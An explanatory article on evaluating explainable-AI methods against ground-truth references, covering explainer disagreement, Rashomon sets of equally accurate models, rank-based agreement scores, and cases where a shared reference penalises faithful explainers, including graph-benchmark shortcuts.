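# Scoring explanations against a ground truth, and how it can hide differences among equally accurate models

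## How are explanations of a model scored against a correct answer?

A machine-learning model learns from examples to turn an input, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Neural networks and other complex models combine their inputs through so many learned parameters that nobody can tell by reading them why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI build methods to explain these outputs, and they need to check whether the explanations are right. One common way is to fix a correct explanation in advance and measure how close each method's explanation comes to it.

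Scoring explanations against a single ground truth works well when there is only one way to do the task, but machine-learning models can often do it in many ways. Two models can be equally accurate while relying on different features of the input, so an accurate explanation of one would be wrong for the other. If researchers score explanations of both models against the same ground truth, the scores may hide this difference.

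Most research on this problem concerns feature-importance explanations, which assign each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. For an input $x$ with $D$ features, the explanation is a vector $e = (e_1, \dots, e_D)$. The size of $e_j$ shows how much feature $j$ mattered, and its sign shows the direction of the effect. In a model that approves or refuses loans, a large positive number for income means that the applicant's income pushed the model strongly towards approval.

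### Explainers and their disagreements

An explainer is a method that produces explanations of a model, usually one that someone else has already trained. LIME, one of the best known, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear regression to the copies closest to the original. The regression coefficients are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each one adds to the groups it could join. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payout.

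Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. They compute the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly. One variant, SmoothGrad, averages the derivative over noisy copies of the input. Another, Gradient × Input, multiplies it by the feature's value. A third, Integrated Gradients, averages it along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input and, in its usual form, multiplies the result by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

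Since these methods compute different quantities, they can give different accounts of the same prediction. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four explainers on a single positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes from a handful of medical measurements. SHAP put glucose first, as a push towards diabetes, and gave body mass index a negative number, meaning a push away from it. Integrated Gradients gave both glucose and body mass index positive numbers and marked blood pressure as the important influence away from diabetes. Plain gradients and LIME produced two further lists. A doctor who wants to know whether the patient's weight counted towards the diagnosis gets opposite answers from SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

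People who use explainers at work often see them disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always run more than one explainer on a prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. The team also compared six explainers on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features per person. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two explainers ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

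Some explainers, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, consistently agreed in these tests. On photographs, LIME and SHAP gave rankings with a correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches of the image. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

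### Models that are equally accurate

All of those disagreements arose with the model held fixed. The choice of model is a separate source of variety. The statistician Leo Breiman described it in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which a crime appears from four conflicting points of view. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on a task. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, take their formal definition from earlier work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici:

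$$\text{Rashomon set} = \{\, f \in F \;:\; \ell(f) \le \ell(f_0) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the class of models under consideration, and $\ell(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ over the whole population. The loss on a single case grows as the prediction gets further from the true answer. The model $f_0$ is the reference, usually the best model found. A model belongs to the set if its average loss exceeds that of $f_0$ by no more than the tolerance $\epsilon$. Researchers can't average over the whole population, so they estimate the loss on data held back from training.

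The size of the set depends heavily on the criterion for "equally accurate". Spieker and colleagues studied models that predict what a car will do in recorded street scenes, and kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best one's performance. All 100 of their decision-tree models and 32 of their 116 graph neural networks qualified. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) instead used a statistical test at the 95% level to compare medical-imaging models with the best one. In their main experiments, they could tell only two models apart from the best. With few test images, models can count as equally accurate under such a test even when their measured accuracy differs quite widely. On one set of breast ultrasound images, it varied by up to 16% within the group.

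The definition concerns average performance, so models that meet it can still make different predictions on individual inputs. *Can we Agree?* (2023) uses a stricter definition, applying the term Rashomon effect only when two models make similar predictions on the same input but show different feature importances.

Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two usages are. Take two classifiers that answer yes or no, each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 cases. Each is wrong on 100 of them. Wherever the two disagree, exactly one is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 200 cases, or 20%, and they reach that figure when their errors never fall on the same case. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove the general version. If the best model has error rate $\hat{R}(h_0)$ and a competitor's error is at most $\epsilon$ higher, the share of cases on which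 they conflict is at most

$$2\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon.$$

They also built an example that reaches the limit, with 100 points and four linear classifiers. Each classifier is right on 75 points, and any two disagree on 50.

Real data can come close to this. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of the defendants. In the medical-imaging study, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 copies of each network that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of cases whose diagnosis depended on the copy used was 1.2% for one network on blood-cell images and 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

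Differing explanations are more surprising when two models make the same prediction than when their predictions differ. The stricter usage picks out this case, in which models reach the same prediction in different ways. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) created it deliberately in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on news articles, varying only the random starting weights, and kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy. The networks' outputs were almost the same. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between two networks was between 0.002 and 0.032. The researchers compared explanations only on inputs where both networks predicted the same class, using the same explainer for both, and still found very high diversity in most cases.

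Some of that diversity could be noise, because LIME and SHAP rely on random sampling and can give different numbers on two runs with the same model and input. Müller and colleagues checked for this separately and found that the default number of samples in a widely used software library was too small for many of their networks, so they raised it to 300 before comparing networks. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) adds an example from a larger collection, the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. One feature ranked first of 20 in the explanation of one model and eleventh in the explanation of another with nearly identical accuracy.

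### Where the correct answer comes from

To score an explainer, researchers need a reference explanation that they treat as correct, also called the ground truth. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the features responsible for the label in the data, or the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has picked up a spurious pattern. Researchers obtain references in several ways, which differ in whether the reference changes with the model and whether it changes with the input.

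Human annotation is the most intuitive source of correct answers. Annotators outline the object in a photograph or mark the words that decide whether a review is favourable, and an explainer scores well if its largest numbers fall inside the outline or on the marked words. The reference changes with the input, since each image or text has its own annotation, but it stays the same for every model because the annotators never looked at any model.

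Researchers can also invent the data and keep the recipe. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, made up 54 loan applicants with three features: job situation $x_1$, credit score $x_2$ and debt relative to income $x_3$, each on a four-step scale. For anyone with a job, they computed

$$8(x_1 - 2)^2 + 3x_2^3 - x_3^4 + 4$$

and accepted the application if the result was at least 32. They obtained a reference for each applicant by putting data from the formula through the same final regression that LIME uses. Then they trained two networks with different layers. Both classified all 54 applicants correctly, and the team scored LIME's explanations of both against the same reference.

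References of this kind never change with the model, but they can change with the input, depending on how the data is generated. Many synthetic datasets have one fixed set of important features for all inputs. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for comparing explainers, includes a generator that places the data in well-separated clusters and gives each cluster its own list of influential features. That list is the reference for every point in the cluster.

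Human annotations and data recipes give the same reference for every model, while a model-derived reference comes from the model being explained. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Its coefficients serve as the reference. They differ between models but are the same for every input. Rawal and colleagues consider this a defect because the explanations being tested are supposed to be about individual predictions. Other researchers write a classifier by hand as a set of rules, so they know which features it uses. If different rules apply to different inputs, the reference also varies by input. Researchers can also remove one part of the input at a time and measure how much the model's output changes, which gives a reference specific to both the model and the input.

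As a shortcut, some researchers treat another explainer's output as the correct answer. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists 19 papers that compare explainers this way, often with SHAP as the standard. The reference answer then depends on both the model and the input. But if SHAP misses something, an explainer that misses the same thing will still score well.

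| Source of the reference | Changes with the model? | Changes with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | No | Yes |
| Recipe that generated the data | No | In some datasets |
| Coefficients of a linear model | Yes | No |
| Known rules of a hand-written classifier | Yes | If different rules apply to different inputs |
| Measured effect of removing part of the input | Yes | Yes |
| Output of another explainer | Yes | Yes |

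### The six agreement scores

OpenXAI measures how close an explanation is to a reference with six scores, which began as a way to compare two explainers without taking either as correct. Krishna and colleagues had asked 25 data scientists what makes two explanations disagree. Most said that the explanations have different top features, rank those features differently, or give them different signs. Sixteen also looked at whether particular pairs of features came in the same order, for instance salary above credit score. Because 24 of the 25 thought that the raw values from different explainers were not comparable, the scores use only ranks and signs. Agarwal and colleagues later replaced the second explainer's output with a reference explanation and called the result ground-truth faithfulness.

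*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) illustrates ranking with an explanation of four features, $e = (0.1, -0.9, 0.3, -0.2)$. Features rank by absolute value, so the order is $x_2, x_3, x_4, x_1$. Suppose we score this explanation against the reference $e^* = (0.05, 0.8, 0.2, -0.5)$, which has the order $x_2, x_4, x_3, x_1$. Four of the scores use only the top $k$ features, and in this example $k = 3$.

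| Score | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same position and sign | 0/3 = 0.00 |
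| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that come in the same order | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Both top-three lists contain $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, so feature agreement is perfect. Only $x_2$ holds the same position in both, and its sign is wrong, which brings signed rank agreement down to zero. Spearman's correlation comes from the differences $d$ between the ranks of each feature. Those are 0, 0, 1 and 1 in size, and with $n = 4$ features

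$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.8.$$

Of the six pairs, only $x_3$ and $x_4$ are in a different order. The explanation gets the direction of the most important feature wrong, yet three of the six scores are still 0.8 or higher.

The score also depends on $k$. In the example, feature agreement falls to one half with $k = 2$, while every possible explanation gets a perfect 1 with $k = 4$. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so feature agreement could never drop below 0.6. To avoid relying on a single $k$, Rawal and colleagues follow earlier work and compute the score for every $k$, then take the area under the resulting curve.

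Agarwal and colleagues applied the scores to logistic regression, a linear model that uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. They used the model's coefficients as the reference. Their results for 1,000 applicants for home-equity credit include a control that assigns importance at random.

| Explainer | Feature | Rank | Sign | Signed rank | Rank correlation | Pairwise |
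|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.946 | 0.923 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.603 |
| Random numbers | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.500 |

On these measures, gradients score perfectly and SHAP scores barely above chance, except on rank agreement, where it scores slightly below. The gradient result follows from algebra. In logistic regression, the derivative of the probability $p$ with respect to feature $j$ is $p(1-p)\beta_j$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient. The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for all features, so the gradient must have the same ranks and signs as the reference for every applicant.

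In a linear model, each SHAP value is roughly the feature's coefficient multiplied by how far the applicant's value is from a baseline. A feature with a large coefficient therefore gets a small SHAP value if the applicant is near the baseline. These values may accurately describe what moved this applicant's result, but they score badly against a list of coefficients. Gradient × Input, which also uses the applicant's values, did about as badly as SHAP. Integrated Gradients scored a perfect 1.000, which makes sense only if the benchmark's version leaves out the usual multiplication by distance from the baseline.

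A neural network has no such list of coefficients, so Agarwal and colleagues used the six scores for logistic regression and perturbation tests for their neural networks. These tests alter the features identified in an explanation and measure how much the output changes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A high agreement score can be evidence of faithfulness or plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people, or the designers of a dataset, expect. In *Unifying VXAI*, a survey of methods for evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) distinguish faithfulness, which they call fidelity, from plausibility and note that the two do not necessarily go together.

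Suppose a network labels a photograph "horse" and the explanation highlights a patch of grass. A viewer cannot tell whether the explainer has failed or the network actually relies on the grass. If the explanation highlights the horse instead, the viewer is likely to approve of both the explainer and the network, and may be wrong about both.

Human annotations mainly measure plausibility. They measure faithfulness only to the extent that the model uses what the annotators marked. Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that a trivial method that highlights the centre of every image can score well against them, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject there. Similarly, a data recipe specifies features chosen by the dataset's designers, which the model may not use. It tests faithfulness if the designers can show that an accurate model has to use those features, as Agarwal and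 colleagues argue for their own generator. Model-derived references aim to measure faithfulness directly.

Many papers that propose new explainers don't evaluate them rigorously by any method. Rawal and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Meike Nauta and others that covered about 300 such papers. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked sensible, and one in seven tested its explainer with users.

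Among automatic methods for evaluating explanations, researchers most often propose comparison with a reference. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 articles, found 362 that introduced an evaluation method or a variant of one, and sorted the methods into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 papers, or about a third of the total, scores explanations on datasets that come with a reference, which is either annotated by humans or known from how synthetic data was generated. The survey lists this group under both plausibility and fidelity. Perturbation tests guided by the explanation come second with 75 papers. Checks against a model whose workings are known, such as a linear model with its coefficients, account for 12. The survey deliberately left out papers that only used an existing method, so everyday practice may differ from these counts.

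## Why can a shared reference hide differences among equally accurate models?

A shared reference depends on the input but not on the model. Let $e^*(x)$ be the reference explanation for input $x$, and let $s$ be the measure of closeness that a benchmark uses. An explanation $e$ of a prediction by model $m$ then scores

$$q(x, m, e) = s(e, e^*(x)).$$

The score compares an explanation with the reference and doesn't take the model into account. For any given input, the reference itself is therefore the highest-scoring explanation, whichever model made the prediction.

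When two models rely on different features, accurate explanations of them cannot both match the reference, so at least one loses points for being accurate. An explainer that returns the reference for every model always gets a perfect score, so no faithful explainer can beat it. Even highlighting the centre of every photograph can score almost as well, without access to the reference or the model.

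### A dog and its background

Suppose two models correctly classify every photograph in a collection that shows dogs on grass and cats on carpets. Model A recognises dogs by the animal itself, and model B recognises them by the grass. Annotators have outlined the dogs, and an explanation's score is the share of its importance that falls inside the outline. Two explainers are scored this way. One is faithful, so it marks what the model uses, while the other ignores the model and always marks the dog.

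| Explainer | Model A (uses the dog) | Model B (uses the grass) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always marks the dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explainer that ignores the model gets the higher score, and it produces the same picture for both models. A developer who relied on it would have no warning that model B will fail on a dog lying on a carpet. If the reference came from each model instead, the faithful explainer would score 1 on both models, and the explainer that ignores the model would score 1 on A and 0 on B.

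The mix of models in the benchmark affects the size of this gap but never reverses it. If a share $p$ of the models use the dog and the rest use the grass, the faithful explainer averages $p$ and the other explainer averages 1. They tie only if every model uses the dog. Similarly, an accurate explanation of a single model that relies 60% on the dog and 40% on the grass scores 0.6, and exaggerating the dog's importance would raise the score.

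Other measures of overlap have the same weakness. A common one, intersection over union, divides the area that the explanation and the outline share by the total area they cover. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explainers, points out that an explainer can score perfectly on this measure by matching the outline, even if the model relies on features outside it.

The faithful explainer's two scores, 1 and 0, reveal the difference between A and B. Someone who already knows that an explainer is faithful can use the annotators' outlines to find models that rely on the background. A shared reference hides the difference when researchers instead use it to decide which explainer to trust.

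### Networks that rely on shortcuts

Some real models behave like Model B. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training images on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals, it still predicted the animal paired with that background 97% of the time.

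The team knew what the network was using, so they could choose a suitable reference, a mask that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. They compared it with the output of 15 explainers, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for random noise. Thirteen explainers scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second reference, but its design partly guaranteed high scores, because the team weighted that mask by each explainer's own output for the background alone. The 13 explainers had at least partly found what the network relied on, and an ordinary benchmark that used outlines of the animals as its reference would have penalised them for it.

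Such shortcuts can also occur naturally in a dataset. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of bird species that appear only against particular backgrounds, such as trees. A network trained on these photographs may use the trees as well as the bird, so an outline of the bird is not a reliable reference for scoring explanations of the network.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that explanation-guided training can also improve an explanation's agreement with an outline without much changing what the model relies on. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added a shortcut that often gave away the right class: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then trained networks with extra objectives that used the garment's outline, and tested each network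 on images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut to find out what it relied on.

Two of the objectives acted on the explanation, by pushing importance towards the garment or penalising importance outside it. They raised the share of importance inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the class. Another objective trained the network on images with everything but the garment removed. Accuracy then rose by up to 4.8 points on average, and the networks relied more on the garment, but agreement with the outline improved less. Ranking these methods by agreement with the outline would therefore have favoured the ones that changed the networks less.

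One network in the experiment was trained on images where the coloured square matched the class 95% of the time. After training with all the objectives combined, it relied more on the garment, and its explanations highlighted the garment much more. Yet these explanations scored lower for faithfulness on a perturbation test than the earlier ones had. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the training apparently shifted the explanations towards the garment more than it shifted the network. They also note that explanations of a network without this training can do well on the perturbation test because they pick out the square, although they do badly against the outline.

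### The blame problem

When an explanation scores badly against a shared reference, the explainer may have misdescribed the model, or the model may work differently from the reference. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this uncertainty the blame problem. High scores are also ambiguous, because the explainer that ignores the model in the dog example scores 1 whether or not it describes the model correctly.

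A little algebra shows how much a score can reveal. Let $e_m$ be the accurate explanation of the model's prediction, which nobody knows, and let $d$ be a distance between explanations. The explainer's real error is $d(e, e_m)$, but the benchmark measures $d(e, e^*)$. Write $g = d(e_m, e^*)$ for the gap between how the model works and the reference. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|d(e, e^*) - g| \;\le\; d(e, e_m) \;\le\; d(e, e^*) + g.$$

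If $g$ is zero, the benchmark measures the real error exactly. If $g$ is large, an explanation that matches the reference perfectly must be badly wrong, and one far from the reference may be perfectly accurate. Researchers therefore need to know $g$ to interpret the score, but to find it they must already know how the model works, which is what they hoped to learn from the explainer.

In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They add that looking at the explanation doesn't solve it either, just as a viewer could not tell what the highlighted grass in the horse photograph meant.

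Adebayo and colleagues found some of this uncertainty in a study with 54 people, who acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed recognition models. When the model relied on the background, most participants said that the explanation had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended selling the model. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median recommendation for this model was 2 among participants who saw plain gradients or SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a normal model. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models.

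According to Akhavan Rahnama, the blame problem affects nearly every way of evaluating explanations, including comparison with human reasoning, references from synthetic data, and tests that alter the input or randomise the model's weights. The one exception is a reference taken from an interpretable model such as logistic regression. Researchers can work out each feature's contribution from that model's formula, so they can blame the explainer for a mismatch. But an explainer that works well on a simple model may still fail on a neural network, which is where people need it.

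### Earlier statements of the objection

Researchers noticed the weakness of shared references several years before anyone connected it with the choice among equally accurate models. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) criticized benchmarks that insert an irrelevant object into an image and require explainers to give it no importance, because this reference assumes that a network cannot learn to use the object. If the network does learn to use it, an explainer that shows this will fail the test, and one that does not will pass.

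Zhang and colleagues proposed four measures that need no annotations. One compares an explainer's most extreme values with approximate Shapley values computed from the network. Despite the paper's title, these Shapley values are a kind of ground truth, derived from the model itself. The measure therefore avoids the fault of a shared reference, but it assumes that Shapley values correctly describe what the network does. Zhang and colleagues report that it doesn't simply favour explainers based on Shapley values, since layer-wise relevance propagation, which isn't based on them, had a clearly lower error than DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

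Mucsányi and colleagues criticise a widely used test on photographs. Researchers draw a box around the region that an explanation highlights and count the explanation as a success if the box's intersection over union with the object's annotated box is at least 50%. They argue that an explainer that does worse on the test might explain the model better, because the model may rely on a region outside the object. An accurate explanation depends on both the input and the model, but the test scores it using only the input and its label. They also warn that people who judge explanations by their own expectations cannot notice when a model relies on something humans have not yet discovered.

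In medical imaging, researchers often score explanations against a doctor's outline of a tumour. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, list the belief in such "true explanations" as one of five fallacies in the field. A mismatch with the outline may come from the model behaving badly, which is worth knowing. They add that nobody can construct a reference for some problems, and that some decisions have several equally valid explanations. They accept that references may be appropriate in highly controlled settings.

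The practice has continued despite the objection. In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticized four earlier approaches to tabular data for defining the reference independently of the model.

These critics mainly ask whether an explanation correctly describes a single model. They say little about comparing models, although their objection applies there too.

### Three principles for scoring explanations

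Rawal and colleagues turned the objection into a requirement that can be checked for any score. In their 2025 paper, they treat the score as a function $q(x, m, e)$ of the input, the model and the explanation, and set out three principles for how it should behave:

- Local contextualization: when the input changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation.
- Model relativism: when the model changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation.
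- On-manifold evaluation: when the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs, the score of an explanation should stay the same.

The "manifold" in the third principle is the region where real data lie. Under this principle, a loan model's output for a five-year-old with two mortgages should not affect the score of an explanation given to a real applicant.

A reference that is fixed for each input and ignores the model violates model relativism. One that is the same for every input to a given model violates local contextualization. Both satisfy on-manifold evaluation, because comparing two lists of numbers requires no further model outputs.

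Model relativism is a modest requirement because it only rules out scores that always favour the same explanation, whatever the model. A score can still favour the same explanation for two models that work in the same way, and even for some pairs that don't. Scoring against a shared reference fails even this requirement, because it favours the same explanation for every possible model.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) restate the principle for Rashomon sets, which they define as sets of models that make similar predictions. If someone swaps a model for another in the set with a different internal mechanism, the score should favour a corresponding change in the explanation. This is stronger than the 2025 wording, which only ruled out a score that never changes its preference.

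The 2026 paper also gives a practical reason for the principle. A bank may have several models that make similar predictions, some of which use race or gender. The bank can't tell which models to avoid from their outputs on ordinary applicants, but it might be able to from explanations. If a fixed reference rewards explainers for giving the same explanation of every model, the bank loses that information. Rawal and colleagues consider the problem most serious in image benchmarks, since many models can detect the same object from different pixels. They support this part of their case with reasoning, not with an experiment that uses a shared reference.

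### The linear example

Both papers illustrate the violation of model relativism with a linear model of two features,

$$m(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2,$$

in which the coefficients are $(\beta_1, \beta_2) = (0.7, 0.3)$ and serve as the reference. Because the six agreement scores use only ranks and signs, any explanation that gives both features positive numbers, with the first one larger, gets full marks. An explanation of $(0.51, 0.49)$ does just as well as $(0.7, 0.3)$.

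Now suppose the coefficients are $(0.99, 0.01)$, which makes the second feature almost irrelevant. The reference has the same order and signs as before, so every possible explanation keeps its score. The same is true for coefficients of $(0.99, 0.98)$ or $(0.02, 0.01)$. Rawal and colleagues call it "absurd" that the scores do not change between such different models, and conclude that the scores violate model relativism. The 2026 paper repeats the argument with coefficients of $(0.5, 0.3)$ and assumes that the new model makes similar predictions to the original.

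The example shows a real defect in the scores, which stay the same because they discard the sizes of the numbers. A shared reference isn't the cause, since the reference here is each model's own coefficients, which change from $(0.7, 0.3)$ to $(0.99, 0.01)$. Two simple checks, which neither paper makes, confirm this explanation.

One possible change to the model is to swap its coefficients, giving $(0.3, 0.7)$. This reverses the order of the reference, so an explanation that ranks the first feature highest drops from a perfect score to zero on rank agreement. The score therefore does not always favour the same explanation, and the example is not a violation as the 2025 paper defines it. If the reference were truly shared, changing the model could not change the score of a given explanation.

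The other check is to keep the reference and replace the agreement scores with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(e, e^*) = \frac{e \cdot e^*}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert e^* \rVert}.$$

It ignores overall scale but takes account of relative size. For the explanation $(0.6, 0.4)$, the first two models give

$$\frac{0.42 + 0.12}{0.721 \times 0.762} = 0.983 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.594 + 0.004}{0.721 \times 0.990} = 0.838.$$

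The table shows the result for all five models in the two papers.

| Coefficients | Ratio of first to second | Rank agreement of (0.6, 0.4) | Cosine similarity of (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 2.3 | 1 | 0.983 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 99 | 1 | 0.838 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.982 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | 2.0 | 1 | 0.992 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 1.7 | 1 | 0.999 |

Cosine similarity correctly gives the explanation its lowest score for the model that barely uses the second feature. It also gives its highest score to a different explanation for each model, one whose numbers are proportional to that model's coefficients. Changing the measure of closeness therefore fixes the linear example, but it can't fix a shared reference, because the reference lacks the information about the model.

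Scores based on ranks can also be too harsh. For the model with coefficients $(0.99, 0.98)$, an explanation of $(0.98, 0.99)$ is almost exact but gets a rank agreement of zero because it reverses the order of the two features. An explanation of $(0.99, 0.01)$ gets a perfect score, even though it nearly dismisses a feature that matters almost as much as the other. The cosine similarities between these explanations and the model's coefficients are 1.000 and 0.718, respectively.

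There are still reasons to use ranks, such as the data scientists' doubts about comparing raw values from different explainers. Akhavan Rahnama argues that ranks may suit tabular data better than cosine similarity because people usually see the features listed from most to least important, but considers the best choice of measure an open question.

### Coefficients and individual predictions

Rawal and colleagues do recognise another weakness of the linear example. Its reference is the same for every input, even though a feature's contribution to a prediction also depends on the feature's value.

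Take the model with coefficients $(0.7, 0.3)$ and an input with $X_1 = 0.1$ and $X_2 = 2$. The first feature adds $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ to the output, and the second adds $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. An explanation that reports these contributions ranks the second feature first, which is correct, but its rank agreement with the coefficients is zero. SHAP scored lower in OpenXAI's test on logistic regression for the same reason. References from interpretable models therefore avoid the blame problem only if researchers take the right numbers from the formula.

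*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) offers a reference that varies with the input. It starts from the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. In logistic regression, the log odds are a sum with one term for each feature:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

The terms $\beta_j x_j$ are the reference for that input. The same approach works for naive Bayes, another simple classifier whose log odds are a sum over features. Akhavan Rahnama prefers this kind of reference to the plain coefficients because it is specific to each prediction.

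When contributions are the reference, even rank-based scores can separate the models in the linear example. For the same input of $(0.1, 2)$, the model with coefficients $(0.99, 0.01)$ has contributions of $0.099$ and $0.02$, so the first feature is more important, whereas the second was more important for the model with $(0.7, 0.3)$. An explanation that ranks the first feature highest now gets a perfect score on the model with $(0.99, 0.01)$ and zero on the other.

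These contributions depend on where each feature's scale starts. A temperature of 0°C contributes nothing to the sum, but the same temperature written as 32°F does, even if the coefficients and the constant $\beta_0$ are adjusted so that the model's output is identical. SHAP usually avoids this dependence by measuring each value from an average over the data, which shifts with the scale. An explainer that measures from a different starting point can therefore score lower against this reference even when it describes the model correctly.

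## Has this happened in published benchmarks?

The clearest published case comes from benchmarks for graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and a graph neural network classifies whole graphs or individual nodes. Explainers for these networks usually score each node or link by importance. To test explainers, researchers often generate random graphs, attach a small pattern called a motif, and make the class depend on the motif. They then use the motif as the ground-truth explanation for every network trained on the data.

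*XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) examines four such datasets and finds that three have a second solution that doesn't require detecting the motif.

### Two ways to classify the same graphs

The second solution uses the average degree, which is the average number of links per node.

| Dataset | Class 0 contains | Class 1 contains | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
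|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | No motif | 3×3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| BA2Motif | Five-node cycle | Five-node house | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | Grid or house | Grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | Blue house | Green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

In the first three datasets, the highest average in class 0 is below the lowest in class 1, so a simple threshold separates the classes perfectly. In HouseColors the ranges are identical, and a network has to use the colours.

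Arithmetic that the paper leaves out explains these figures. A graph with $N$ nodes and $E$ links has an average degree of $2E/N$. The figures fit random graphs without loops, which have one fewer link than nodes. Joining a five-node cycle to such a graph makes the number of links equal to the number of nodes, so the average degree is exactly 2. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra link, which raises the average to $2 + 2/N$, or 2.08 for a graph of 25 nodes.

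A network doesn't even need to compute an average. It can subtract 2 from each node's degree $d_v$ and add up the results:

$$\sum_v (d_v - 2) = 2E - 2N.$$

The total is −2 or 6 on BA2grid and 0 or 2 on BA2Motif. On GridHouse it is 2 or 6 in one class and 10 in the other. Only nodes with at least three links raise the total, and Fontanesi and colleagues used these nodes as a second reference.

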